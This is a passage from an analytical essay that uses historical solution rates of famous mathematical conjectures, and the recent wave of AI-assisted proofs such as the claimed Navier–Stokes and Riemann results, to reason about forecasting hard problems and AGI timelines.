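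It's easy to misread these studies as agreeing exactly. Hisano and Sornette have a mean wait of 100 years, and Bergal's summary rounds the half-life to "about 100 years". A mean of 100 years is a half-life of only 69, and a half-life of 117 years is a mean of 169. On a common scale, with the hazard constant throughout, the results are:

| Study | Hazard per year | Half-life | Mean wait | Solved within 2 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
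|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman and Courtland | 1.3% | 53 years | 76 years | 2.6% | 12% | 32% |
| Hisano and Sornette | 1.0% | 69 years | 100 years | 2.0% | 9.5% | 26% |
| AI Impacts | 0.6% | 117 years | 169 years | 1.2% | 5.8% | 16% |

The top row assumes that Arbesman and Courtland meant a 50 percent chance over the 53 years from 1971 to 2024. Their study included no open problems, so its rate is unsurprisingly the fastest. The bottom row is the source of the 1/170 a year that Tom Davidson later used in his model of AI timelines.

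Hisano and Sornette's estimate is about 1.7 times that of AI Impacts, even though both used Wikipedia. Some of the gap may come from their different methods and from Hisano and Sornette's decision to drop short waits. The two samples must overlap a good deal, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples. The forecaster Nuño Sempere later used a larger set of 206 conjectures.

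At the two lower rates, an expert who predicted for every famous open conjecture that nobody would solve it within ten years would be right more than nine times in ten. Over thirty years, such predictions would be right only about 74 to 84 percent of the time. Being 99 percent sure about ten years would require a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a sixth to a tenth of what these studies found.

### The forecast for P versus NP

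Hisano and Sornette also revisited the question that had started the argument, and put the chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024 at 41 percent. They called the earlier estimate of 50 percent "rather optimistic" but of the right order of magnitude. They wrote that they had combined the 1 percent rate with the growth in the number of mathematicians.

A recalculation suggests a simpler explanation. Stephen Cook stated the P versus NP problem precisely in 1971, 53 years before 2024. At a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of a solution within 53 years is 1 − exp(−0.53), or 41 percent. This would be the right forecast for someone in 1971, or for someone who had heard nothing about the problem since. But in 2012 the problem was known to be still open. Under a constant hazard, the 41 years already past don't affect future chances, so the chance of a solution in the remaining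 12 years was 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

Growth in the number of mathematicians doesn't fully explain the gap. If the annual hazard was 1 percent in 2012 and rose by 2 percent a year, a conjecture still open in 2012 had about a 13 percent chance of being solved by 2024. If the hazard was already 1 percent in 1971 and rose at the same rate, that chance was about 27 percent.

The mistake also makes the answer depend on when the problem began. Lipton and Regan (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, note that one could date the problem to 1956, when Kurt Gödel wrote about it in a letter to John von Neumann. Counting from 1956 would raise the 41 percent to 49 percent and leave the 11 percent unchanged.

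Nobody had settled the problem by 2024, and it is still open in December 2026. Computational Complexity now ranks it as the biggest open problem in mathematics and advises against expecting AI to settle it soon. The outcome doesn't refute any of these forecasts, since an event with a 50 percent chance fails to happen half the time, but it favors the 11 percent forecast over the 50 percent one by a likelihood ratio of 0.89/0.50, or about 1.8.

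The specialists' own guesses were close to the base rate. Gasarch (2002) polled theoretical computer scientists, and 79 of them guessed when someone would resolve P versus NP. Five chose the years up to 2009 and 12 chose the 2010s, so 22 percent expected an answer by the end of 2019. A hazard of 1 percent a year gives 16 percent for the same 18 years. The comparison is loose, because each person picked a single period and the 22 percent measures the spread of opinions, not anyone's probability. Still, although these people knew the problem very well, their guesses as a group were much like those of someone who knew only that it was famous.

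### Whether old problems are harder

A constant hazard implies that a conjecture open for 300 years has the same chance of being settled next year as one posed last spring. Lipton and Regan found this hard to reconcile with the doomsday argument, which philosophers have used to estimate how long humanity will last. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 75 percent chance that no more than three quarters of its life is over, in which case it will last for at least another third of its present age. On this reasoning, the longer a problem has been open, the longer it is likely to remain open.

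The two approaches begin to conflict at about 87 years. The doomsday rule gives a conjecture of that age a 75 percent chance of surviving another 29 years, and an annual hazard of 1 percent gives it slightly less. The gap is wider for older conjectures. A 100-year-old conjecture has a 67 percent chance of lasting another 50 years under the doomsday rule and about 61 percent under the 1 percent hazard.

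Lipton and Regan report a much wider gap, with 36 percent instead of 61, because they also used a rate of 2 percent a year, which seemed to fit even better once the short waits were excluded. But the 2 percent curve in Hisano and Sornette's paper describes the growth in new conjectures and the limit this growth imposes on the records, not how fast mathematicians solve conjectures.

The doomsday rule also rests on a weak premise, that a person first encounters a problem at a random point in its lifetime. Regan heard of P versus NP in 1979, eight years after Cook stated it, so the rule would have made him 75 percent confident of a solution by 2003. Lipton heard of it within months of Cook's statement, so under the rule he would have expected an answer almost at once. People who work in a field meet its problems early, so the rule gives them forecasts that are much too short.

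A better reason to think that old problems are harder is that easier ones tend to be solved sooner. This reason doesn't depend on anyone's random encounter with a problem. Suppose half the conjectures on a list have a hazard of 2 percent a year and half have a hazard of 0.5 percent, for an initial average of 1.25 percent. After 100 years, mathematicians have solved most of the easier half, and about 82 percent of the remaining conjectures belong to the harder half. The average hazard has dropped to about 0.8 percent, although no individual conjecture has become harder. Hisano and Sornette's data include too few long waits to rule out a decline of this size.

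The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed, is a very old problem that was eventually solved. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it was still open in 2012, so it counted then as a censored wait of 153 years. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) records that Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that a proof had been found and formally verified, which ended the wait at 167 years. A wait that long is not extraordinary. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, 19 percent of conjectures last at least as long, and at the AI Impacts rate 37 percent do. AI helped produce the proof, which may mean that the hazard is now rising.

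Ivan Gusev, a commenter on Lipton and Regan's post, suggested that the chance of a solution rises sharply when a new mathematical tool arrives and falls once people have tried it on everything, so calendar time is the wrong thing to measure. If so, a constant 1 percent averages long quiet periods with short busy ones, and is too high for most years and much too low for a few.

### Which conjectures people remember

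All three studies used problems that people still talked about decades later. Leaving out the forgotten problems raises the estimated rate in some ways and lowers it in others.

| Source of bias | Effect on the estimated solution rate |
|---|---|
| Conjectures become famous partly by resisting proof | Too low for conjectures in general |
| People forget conjectures that someone solved quickly | Too low |
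| People forget old conjectures that nobody ever solved | Too high |
| Recent solutions attract extra attention | Too high |
| Few conjectures are several centuries old | Unreliable at long waits, in no fixed direction |
| There are more mathematicians than there used to be | Probably too low for the present day |

Hisano and Sornette suspected that lists of conjectures had a severe gap because easy problems are forgotten. A question that a colleague answers within three years usually becomes a theorem named after the colleague and is never listed as a conjecture. Bergal raises the opposite possibility for the distant past. Histories of mathematics include a conjecture from 1750 that someone proved in 1850, but one that produced no results may have been lost with the letters that contained it. Nobody has measured either effect, so it isn't clear which is larger.

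Newer collections also overrepresent solved problems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, a review from August 2026, found 717 named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, and only 103 were still open. These counts don't show how often AI succeeds, because mathematicians seldom write papers about problems they fail to solve.

The growth in the number of mathematicians matters less than it might seem, because conjectures multiplied at about the same rate, so the number of mathematicians per conjecture may not have changed much. Hisano and Sornette found that the cumulative number of solutions grew faster than the number of conjectures, at 3.5 percent a year against 2 percent, which may mean that mathematicians became more productive. But solutions would outpace conjectures for a while in any young collection, because the first conjectures take time to solve. Famous problems are also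 an exception, because they can attract a growing share of the best mathematicians.

Hisano and Sornette counted disproved conjectures as closed, so a solution rate of 1 percent includes refutations. This would make the estimates too optimistic for AI. Refuting a conjecture answers the mathematical question, but showing that a design for AGI couldn't work would only rule out one candidate, without bringing AGI any closer to existing.

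Bergal offers the half-life as a guide to AI only to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble those in mathematics. AGI resembles the conjectures in these samples in one respect. It is well known because it has been an ambition for some seventy years and nobody has achieved it, and conjectures get onto Wikipedia's list in the same way. A rate for famous conjectures would therefore be a better guide to AGI than a rate for all conjectures, which would include obscure ones solved within a few years. This makes the samples' bias toward fame less of a fault here than in a study of mathematicians' productivity, which Hisano and Sornette set out to measure.

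## Fixed lists of open problems followed over time

All three survival studies depend on which conjectures people remembered to write down. A list published while every problem on it is still open avoids most of this difficulty. The compiler can't favor problems that will later be solved, because nobody knows yet which those are, and problems that nobody solves stay on the list. Later readers also know how many problems the list started with.

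People who compile such lists choose problems they consider important and hard, so the results apply only to problems of that sort. A famous list also draws people to its problems, sometimes with prize money, so they may be solved sooner than they otherwise would be. Most lists are also short, so luck has a large effect on the number solved.

### Hilbert's 23 problems

David Hilbert presented ten open problems at a congress in Paris in August 1900 and later published the full list of 23. By the usual classification, they stood as follows at the end of 2025:

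| Status | Problems, with year of solution where there is a clear one | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 3 (1900), 17 (1927), 7 (1934), 19 (1957), 14 (1959), 10 (1970), 21 (1989), 18 (1998), 20 (gradually) | 9 |
| Partly solved, or solved in a way that some mathematicians dispute | 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 11, 12, 15, 22 | 9 |
| Open | 8, 13, 16 | 3 |
| Too vague to solve | 4, 23 | 2 |

Some answers are disputed because they aren't the kind Hilbert expected. His first problem asks whether any infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. By 1963, Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen had shown that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute that such a set exists, and mathematicians disagree about whether that settles the question. An accepted solution can also turn out to be wrong. Josip Plemelj published a solution to problem 21 in 1908,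 and mathematicians accepted it for decades before Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample in 1989.

Hilbert's list has 21 problems if the two vague ones are left out. After 125 years, mathematicians had fully solved 9 of them, or 43 percent. Counting partial and disputed solutions raises the total to 18, or 86 percent. Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1 percent a year implies that 71 percent would be solved by then, and the AI Impacts rate implies 52 percent. Hilbert's list is therefore consistent with both rates but doesn't favor either, because the share solved depends mostly on what counts as a solution.

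On the strict count, progress was slow at first. Mathematicians had fully solved only two of the 21 problems by 1930. If each unsolved problem had a 1 percent chance of being solved each year, they would have solved about five. Someone who predicted in 1900, for each problem, that nobody would fully solve it within thirty years would have been right about 19 of the 21.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 answers the best-known part of Hilbert's problem 8. The problem also includes the Goldbach and twin prime conjectures, which don't follow from the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof only moves problem 8 from open to partly solved.

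### Sempere's 206 conjectures and Laplace's rule

Nuño Sempere took his 206 conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in November 2022 and predicted how many would be solved. He wanted to test whether a simple rule that uses only a conjecture's age predicts well. He published the data as *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (2022) and explained the forecast on his blog, in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*.

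Laplace's rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, it assumes that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n years of failure, low values have become more likely than high ones, and the average works out as:

P(solved next year) = 1/(n + 2)

P(solved within k years) = k/(n + k + 1)

The rule gives a conjecture that has been open for 20 years a 4.5 percent chance of being solved in the next year, and one open for 98 years a 1 percent chance. P versus NP was 41 years old in 2012, so the rule gives it a 22 percent chance of being solved by 2024, about twice what a constant 1 percent chance per year would give. For old conjectures, the rule gives almost the same probabilities as the doomsday argument.

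The rule works badly for new conjectures. It gives a conjecture posed today a 50 percent chance of being solved within a year if each year counts as a trial, and a 92 percent chance if each month does. The unit hardly matters for old conjectures. After 20 years without a solution, switching from years to months raises the chance for the next year only from 4.5 to 4.7 percent. Sempere suggested that adding imaginary earlier failures could correct the starting assumption.

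His forecasts can be compared with the number of solutions that a constant hazard would produce among 206 conjectures:

| Years from November 2022 | Sempere's 90 percent interval | Expected at 1% a year | Expected at the AI Impacts rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 to 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 to 24 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 23 to 40 | 20 | 12 |

Laplace's rule predicts more solutions because it gives young conjectures high chances, and the list includes many fairly young ones. Counting the solved conjectures could therefore show whether young ones are solved at a higher rate than old ones. The first deadline passed in November 2025, but Sempere's page gives no result, and nobody else seems to have published one.

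A count at the five-year deadline in 2027 will be harder to interpret because AI has begun solving conjectures. One reader had already pointed out in 2022 that solution rates for different conjectures probably rise and fall together, so the 206 conjectures might be closer to a single observation than to 206 separate ones. Sempere's intervals assume the conjectures are independent, so they are too narrow if the reader was right.

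### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems scattered through papers and letters. Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in early 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that he started with a couple of hundred and had nearly 1,000 by August 2025. A year later there were 1,217, of which 565 were solved and 652 open. Because Bloom kept adding problems, comparing the share solved at two dates doesn't show how quickly problems were being solved.

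Changes of status are more useful. On Bloom's site, 111 problems moved from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, or between five and six a month. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math*, AI tools helped to move about 100 more between October 2025 and February 2026, or roughly 25 a month. So at most about 465 of the 565 can have been marked as solved before October 2025.

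Most of those 100 changes came from better literature searches. Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University and Mark Sellke of OpenAI, for example, used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine problems besides the one that prompted their search. Scientific American counted at least two cases by February in which a language model produced an original proof with little human help. In other cases, models combined known theorems into a new solution, often in conversation with a mathematician.

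Two teams led by Google DeepMind also reported how many problems they tried. In January 2026, one team reported running its Gemini model on 700 problems marked open. The model solved four and found old solutions to nine more. In May, another team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 problems by itself, or 2.5 percent, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

The literature finds also show that a problem experts call open may already have a published solution. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had solved problem 1089, but nobody had connected the two until Gemini did. Erdős himself had resolved problem 333 in 1977. At least 9 of the 700 "open" problems that DeepMind tried already had published solutions, so "nobody knows how to solve this" was false for each of them. These were mostly obscure questions, and a published solution to a famous problem would be much harder to overlook.

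Success has been rarer on harder problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI models on a fixed list of 68 problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty. Each model had a budget of $300 per problem and had to write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four models solved none. The test was meant to correct for the fact that developers announce successes but rarely mention failures, which leaves the success rate unknown.

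### The Millennium Prize Problems

In May 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven open problems. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced the solution on 8 September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician found with the company's model Claude, followed on 20 November. The other four problems, P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the mass gap question in Yang–Mills theory, remain open.

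At a constant hazard h per year, the expected number of solutions among seven problems after 26.5 years is 7 × (1 − exp(−26.5h)). This is 1.6 at Hisano and Sornette's rate and 1.0 at the AI Impacts rate. Three solutions is more than expected, but not by enough to cast much doubt on either rate.

The timing is much harder to explain. If each open problem has a hazard of h a year, its chance of being solved in any particular period of eleven weeks (0.21 years) is about 0.21h. Six open problems make 15 pairs, so the chance that at least two are solved in that period is about 15 × (0.21h)². At a hazard of 1 percent a year, this is about 1 in 15,000.

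That figure overstates the surprise, because nobody chose the autumn of 2026 in advance. Two solutions close together at any time since 2000 would have attracted the same attention. For a given pair of problems, the chance that mathematicians solve at least one within 26.5 years is 1 − exp(−53h), and the chance that the other follows within eleven weeks is about 0.21h. Multiplying these two chances and the 21 possible pairs among seven problems gives 1.8 percent at the higher rate.

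| | At 1% a year | At the AI Impacts rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected solutions, 2000 to late 2026 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Chance of three or more | 21% | 7% |
| Chance of two or more in a particular eleven weeks | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Chance of two within eleven weeks of each other at any time | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The solutions could be a coincidence, but they fit far better with AI having made open problems easier to solve. Suppose AI had raised the hazard of each problem to 50 percent a year by September 2026. The chance of at least two solutions in eleven weeks would have been 11 percent, about 1,700 times as high as at the old rate of 1 percent. Someone who had given this hypothesis a 1 percent chance beforehand should then have been about 95 percent confident in it. The 50 percent figure is invented, and choosing it after the solutions appeared makes the hypothesis look stronger than it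 should, but a hazard of 10 or 20 percent would also fit much better than 1 percent.

The attempts weren't independent either. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI started one model on all six remaining problems on 1 September, after rumors that two of them had been solved. Levent Alpöge, who later announced the Riemann proof, had spent nearly a year on problems closely related to Navier–Stokes. Competition between a few laboratories can lead them to solve mathematically unrelated problems around the same time.

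### One tool, many problems

The same change shows up on much longer lists. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27 percent. The proofs covered 90 problems from a ranking of the 500 most important. If each unsolved problem had a 1 percent chance of being solved each year, mathematicians would have needed about 20 years to solve 90 of the 500.

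The ranking is ProofAtlas's *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which uses language models to judge importance. Each edition lists only problems that are still open or whose claimed solutions are under dispute or review, so anyone measuring progress has to keep an old edition and check which of its problems have since been solved. Counting solutions in the newest edition would be the opposite of the mistake made with the eighteen solved problems, because that edition leaves out problems with accepted solutions.

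Most solutions to leading problems now involve AI. *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026) quotes the risk researcher Damon Binder, who counts 95 problems from a top-300 ranking that were resolved in 2026. People working without AI resolved seven, a little over 2 percent of the 300, which is close to historical rates. AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88, or 29 percent. Unaided mathematicians might have solved some of those 88 if people weren't changing what they work on. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying because there was no longer any point.

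A new tool that helps with many problems at once can make past solution rates misleading. Suppose that in 95 percent of years each problem on a list has a 0.5 percent chance of being solved, and in the other 5 percent a new tool raises that chance to 10.5 percent for the year. The average is exactly 1 percent a year, and each problem has the usual 10 percent chance of being solved within a decade. But 60 percent of decades contain no year with a new tool. Anyone who measured the rate in such a decade would get about 0.5 percent, half the true average. Following a thousand problems instead of a hundred would hardly help, because no new tool would have raised the chances for any of them during that decade.

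In this example, the hazard falls back after a year. But if the tool stays in use and keeps improving, as AI has so far, the old average is too low for the years that follow. A rate measured while a new tool is solving the problems that suit it may instead be far too high for the problems left over. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Terence Tao described the models of early 2026 as very good at searching long lists for "low-hanging fruit". The proofs of the following autumn went well beyond that, but more than nine in ten of OpenAI's 4,000 problems still had no full solution.

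The problems that remain open don't all come from one branch of mathematics. AI succeeded first in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, the fields of most Erdős problems, but the October results cover most broad areas of mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science alone. Lucky counterexamples make up only 21 percent of the 372 successes. Nearly all of the 68 problems that Bloom picked for difficulty were still unsolved after the test, and four Millennium problems are still open.

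None of these lists can show how much AI speeds up work on problems without an exact statement. Hilbert's fourth and twenty-third problems, for example, are too vague to solve, however good the tools. A computer can also check a mathematical proof, so a model can try thousands of ideas and quickly discard the bad ones. To check a design for AGI, researchers have to train the system and test it, so the hazard for AGI may have risen much less than the hazard for conjectures.

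## How long before a proof experts could see an approach

Unlike solution rates, case histories of famous problems can show whether anyone could see the solutions coming. To do so, they must record what leading experts thought shortly before success and when the approach that eventually worked became visible. The two-stage model used invented averages of two and ten years for the time between the approach becoming visible and the proof.

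### Hilbert's ranking

In a lecture in Göttingen around 1920, David Hilbert named three problems in number theory that were easy to state and very hard to solve. His student Carl Ludwig Siegel never forgot the lecture, which Constance Reid describes in her biography *Hilbert* (1970). Encouraged by recent progress, Hilbert hoped to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He said Fermat's Last Theorem needed new methods, but perhaps the youngest people in the audience would see it proved. The third problem was to show that 2^√2 is transcendental, which means that it doesn't solve any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Hilbert said that nobody in the hall would live to see that proved.

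The proofs came in the opposite order. Aleksandr Gelfond published the key method in 1929, and Rodion Kuzmin extended it to 2^√2 the next year, while Hilbert was still alive. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was not proved until 2026.

The story is weak evidence that experts rank problems badly, because three problems can be solved in six different orders and a random ranking would be exactly backwards one time in six. Hilbert's reasoning is more instructive. He was most hopeful about the problem on which people were visibly making progress, but it took another 106 years, while the problem that no one seemed to know how to approach took about ten.

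Hilbert may have been less sure than Siegel's story suggests. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Hilbert also said that if he woke after sleeping for a thousand years, he would first ask whether anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

### Routes that experts could see but not follow

Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Over the next three centuries, mathematicians proved this for many values of n but found no way to cover them all. In 1984, Gerhard Frey suggested one. From any solution with a prime exponent p, he could build the curve

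y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

Frey thought this curve would be too strange to be modular. Roughly, a curve is modular if its arithmetic matches that of a very symmetrical kind of function. But according to the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, which dates from the 1950s, every curve of this type is modular. In 1986, Ken Ribet proved that Frey was right, so anyone who proved enough of the conjecture would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

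Many experts thought this only linked one hopeless problem to another. In *Fermat's Last Theorem* (1997), Simon Singh quotes Ribet, who had considered the conjecture completely inaccessible, and John Coates, Wiles's doctoral supervisor, who hadn't expected to see a proof in his lifetime. Both men were speaking after Wiles had succeeded, so their recollections are weaker evidence than forecasts recorded at the time would be. Wiles began work in 1986 and announced a proof in June 1993, but a referee then found a gap. By Singh's account, Wiles was close to giving up when he saw how to repair it in September 1994, which suggests that even he had little warning of the last step.

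The Poincaré conjecture took longer to prove once experts could see an approach. Henri Poincaré asked in 1904 whether the three-dimensional sphere is the only finite three-dimensional space without an edge in which every loop can shrink to a point. In 1982, Richard Hamilton introduced Ricci flow, a process that evens out the curvature of a space much as heat spreads through metal. He proved that the flow turns certain spaces into spheres. In other spaces, it can pinch off a neck or form other singularities, where the curvature becomes infinite. Hamilton proposed cutting these out and restarting the flow, but he couldn't rule out one troublesome shape, the cigar.

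Grigori Perelman ruled it out in the first of three papers posted in 2002 and 2003. He told Sylvia Nasar and David Gruber, for their *New Yorker* article *Manifold Destiny* (2006), that he had seen no sign of progress by Hamilton after early 1992. To someone checking in 2001, the programme would have seemed stuck for half of its nearly twenty years, but it was the right approach and the proof was a year away.

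Yitang Zhang's theorem on prime numbers is a popular example of a breakthrough without warning. In 2013 Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Nobody had previously proved this for any fixed limit. The problem is a weaker form of one Alphonse de Polignac posed in 1849.

Experts were surprised mostly by who solved it. In 2005, Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım developed a method that would give a fixed limit if primes were spread slightly more evenly than anyone could prove. Leading experts tried and failed to prove the missing piece, Andrew Granville told Erica Klarreich for *Unheralded Mathematician Bridges the Prime Gap* (2013). Zhang proved a restricted version that was enough. A few months later, James Maynard got a much smaller limit by changing the 2005 method in a different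 way that didn't need Zhang's hardest step. So experts had known of a workable method for eight years and missed an easier way to complete the proof.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether a smooth fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere. In June 2026, Joseph Howlett wrote that experts had previously told him the problem was centuries beyond their grasp. He reported in *Humans and AI race to ‘blow up’ math’s toughest equations* (2026) that recent results had by then convinced some prominent mathematicians that they were close to a solution, while others still doubted how far AI could take them. OpenAI announced its solution three months later.

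The approach relied on a term for an outside force acting on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute includes this term in its statement of the problem, but mathematicians usually left it out because they assumed it didn't affect whether a flow could blow up. From about 2023, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa published results suggesting that the force could itself cause the blow-up. *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up this idea about a year before the solution, using Anthropic's models. Their progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they proved blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

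OpenAI's result followed on 8 September. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes how a group of 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, produced a proof that a computer then checked. Credit for the proof is disputed. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Buckmaster had posted an account of his own progress hours before OpenAI's result. In that account, he alleged that OpenAI had sent the decisive prompt after hearing about his and Alpöge's work. OpenAI denied the allegations the same day.

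The dispute affects the credit more than the lead time. If Buckmaster is right, rumours of a promising approach helped a rival finish, and a visible approach shortens the wait for everyone who hears of it. If OpenAI is right, two groups reached the last stage within weeks of each other. Either way, the human programme was about three years old, and an expert who predicted "centuries" when it began would have been wrong by a factor of at least thirty.

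### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann wrote that he had set aside the search for a proof of his hypothesis "after some fleeting vain attempts". In March 2026, Terence Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians still valued the problem so highly because they were "pretty sure" a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked before. Williams (2026) quotes this in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* and adds that Tao later speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

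Other forecasters were more optimistic, though not by enough:

- In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s. Just before it came, their date was about 2035, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mowshowitz notes that many of them don't update their forecasts continuously, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier.
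- Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, as Williams reports. A hazard of 1 percent a year for each of the five problems left after Navier–Stokes would have given less than 2 percent, so they had already allowed for a large effect from AI.

The first clear sign of a route to proving the Riemann hypothesis came on 6 October 2026. The hypothesis says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, in the middle of a strip. Nobody had been able to rule out zeros arbitrarily close to the strip's edges, which are half a unit from the line, until an OpenAI proof showed that no zero lies more than 3/8 of a unit from the line. Mathematicians had long expected even this weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, to need new concepts, but Quanta Magazine's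 *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof revealed hidden connections among old ones.

Alpöge, working with Claude, began from that day's results. By his timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises, the full proof was complete 41 days later, on 16 November. It is derived from a technique that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a simpler version of the problem, which involves algebraic curves instead of ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting, after which Claude outpaced him. At a dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether AI was still several years from proving the hypothesis, and he advised against being sure of such things.

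The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes compiling all 175,187 files on university servers and running them through a second, independently written checker, with no errors. The Lean community ran its own checks and also examined whether the formal statement matches Riemann's hypothesis. As Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, none of this explains the argument, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's 265-page guide still relies on thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove.

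In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), one expert said that Alpöge's outline read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. A specialist judging the approach from the outline alone would have called it worthless. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), by the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, compares Alpöge to someone who has found a book containing a proof and taken it off the shelf, and concludes, "Now the work on RH can begin."

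Tao may have been right about the mathematics. A number theorist whom Torres cites says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which could well involve links between areas that nobody had connected. If so, he correctly described in March what was missing, and it was found by November. Knowing what kind of idea the proof needed didn't help anyone predict when it would come.

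### P versus NP

Two specialists currently disagree about P versus NP, and nobody knows yet who is right. Scott Aaronson, who works on the theory of computation at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on 25 November 2026 that he felt "in my bones", for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson 2026). He had two recent results in mind.

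One was a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a version of the problem about formulas built only from addition and multiplication. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas differ only in that the determinant has some minus signs. The determinant is easy to compute, and the new result shows that the permanent is not. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof on 23 November. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, researchers had regarded the problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. He expects the method to avoid the "natural proofs" barrier, a 1990s result that rules out a broad family of arguments if strong cryptography exists.

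The other result, which OpenAI released the next day, set a lower limit on the time any method needs to multiply large tables of numbers. Aaronson had never expected proving such a limit to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

Lance Fortnow, who has also spent his career on the subject, disagrees. In December, he wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that there are no good approaches and that he won't see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every possible fast algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and nobody understands computation well enough to do that. He compares using LLMs on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

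A reader, Patrick, replied that people could once have said the same of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which also required ruling out every possible arrangement. It has since been proved with techniques that didn't exist when Kepler posed it. Patrick added that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow's confidence amounts to being sure that humans would fail for centuries.

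Fortnow's own record gives some reason for doubt. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs for him within five years. He has given up predicting what it will prove next, except that he thinks P versus NP needs techniques AI won't invent on its own. The experts who expected the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts made a similar judgement. Even the old hazard of 1 percent a year gives a 22 percent chance of a solution within 25 years, so confidence that P versus NP will stay unsolved for a lifetime needs a strong reason to think it is harder than other famous problems. Fortnow offers a reason, but it depends on judging the problem's difficulty, which experts got wrong in the other cases.

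There are also reasons to doubt Aaronson's feeling. A proof of P ≠ NP could follow VP ≠ VNP within weeks, as the full Riemann hypothesis followed the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. But VP ≠ VNP could also resemble Hamilton's 1982 theorem, which settled a special case of the Poincaré conjecture twenty years before the full proof. Hilbert, too, was encouraged by recent progress on the Riemann hypothesis. The day before his more confident post, Aaronson wrote that the proof might come tomorrow or in a year and that nobody knew.

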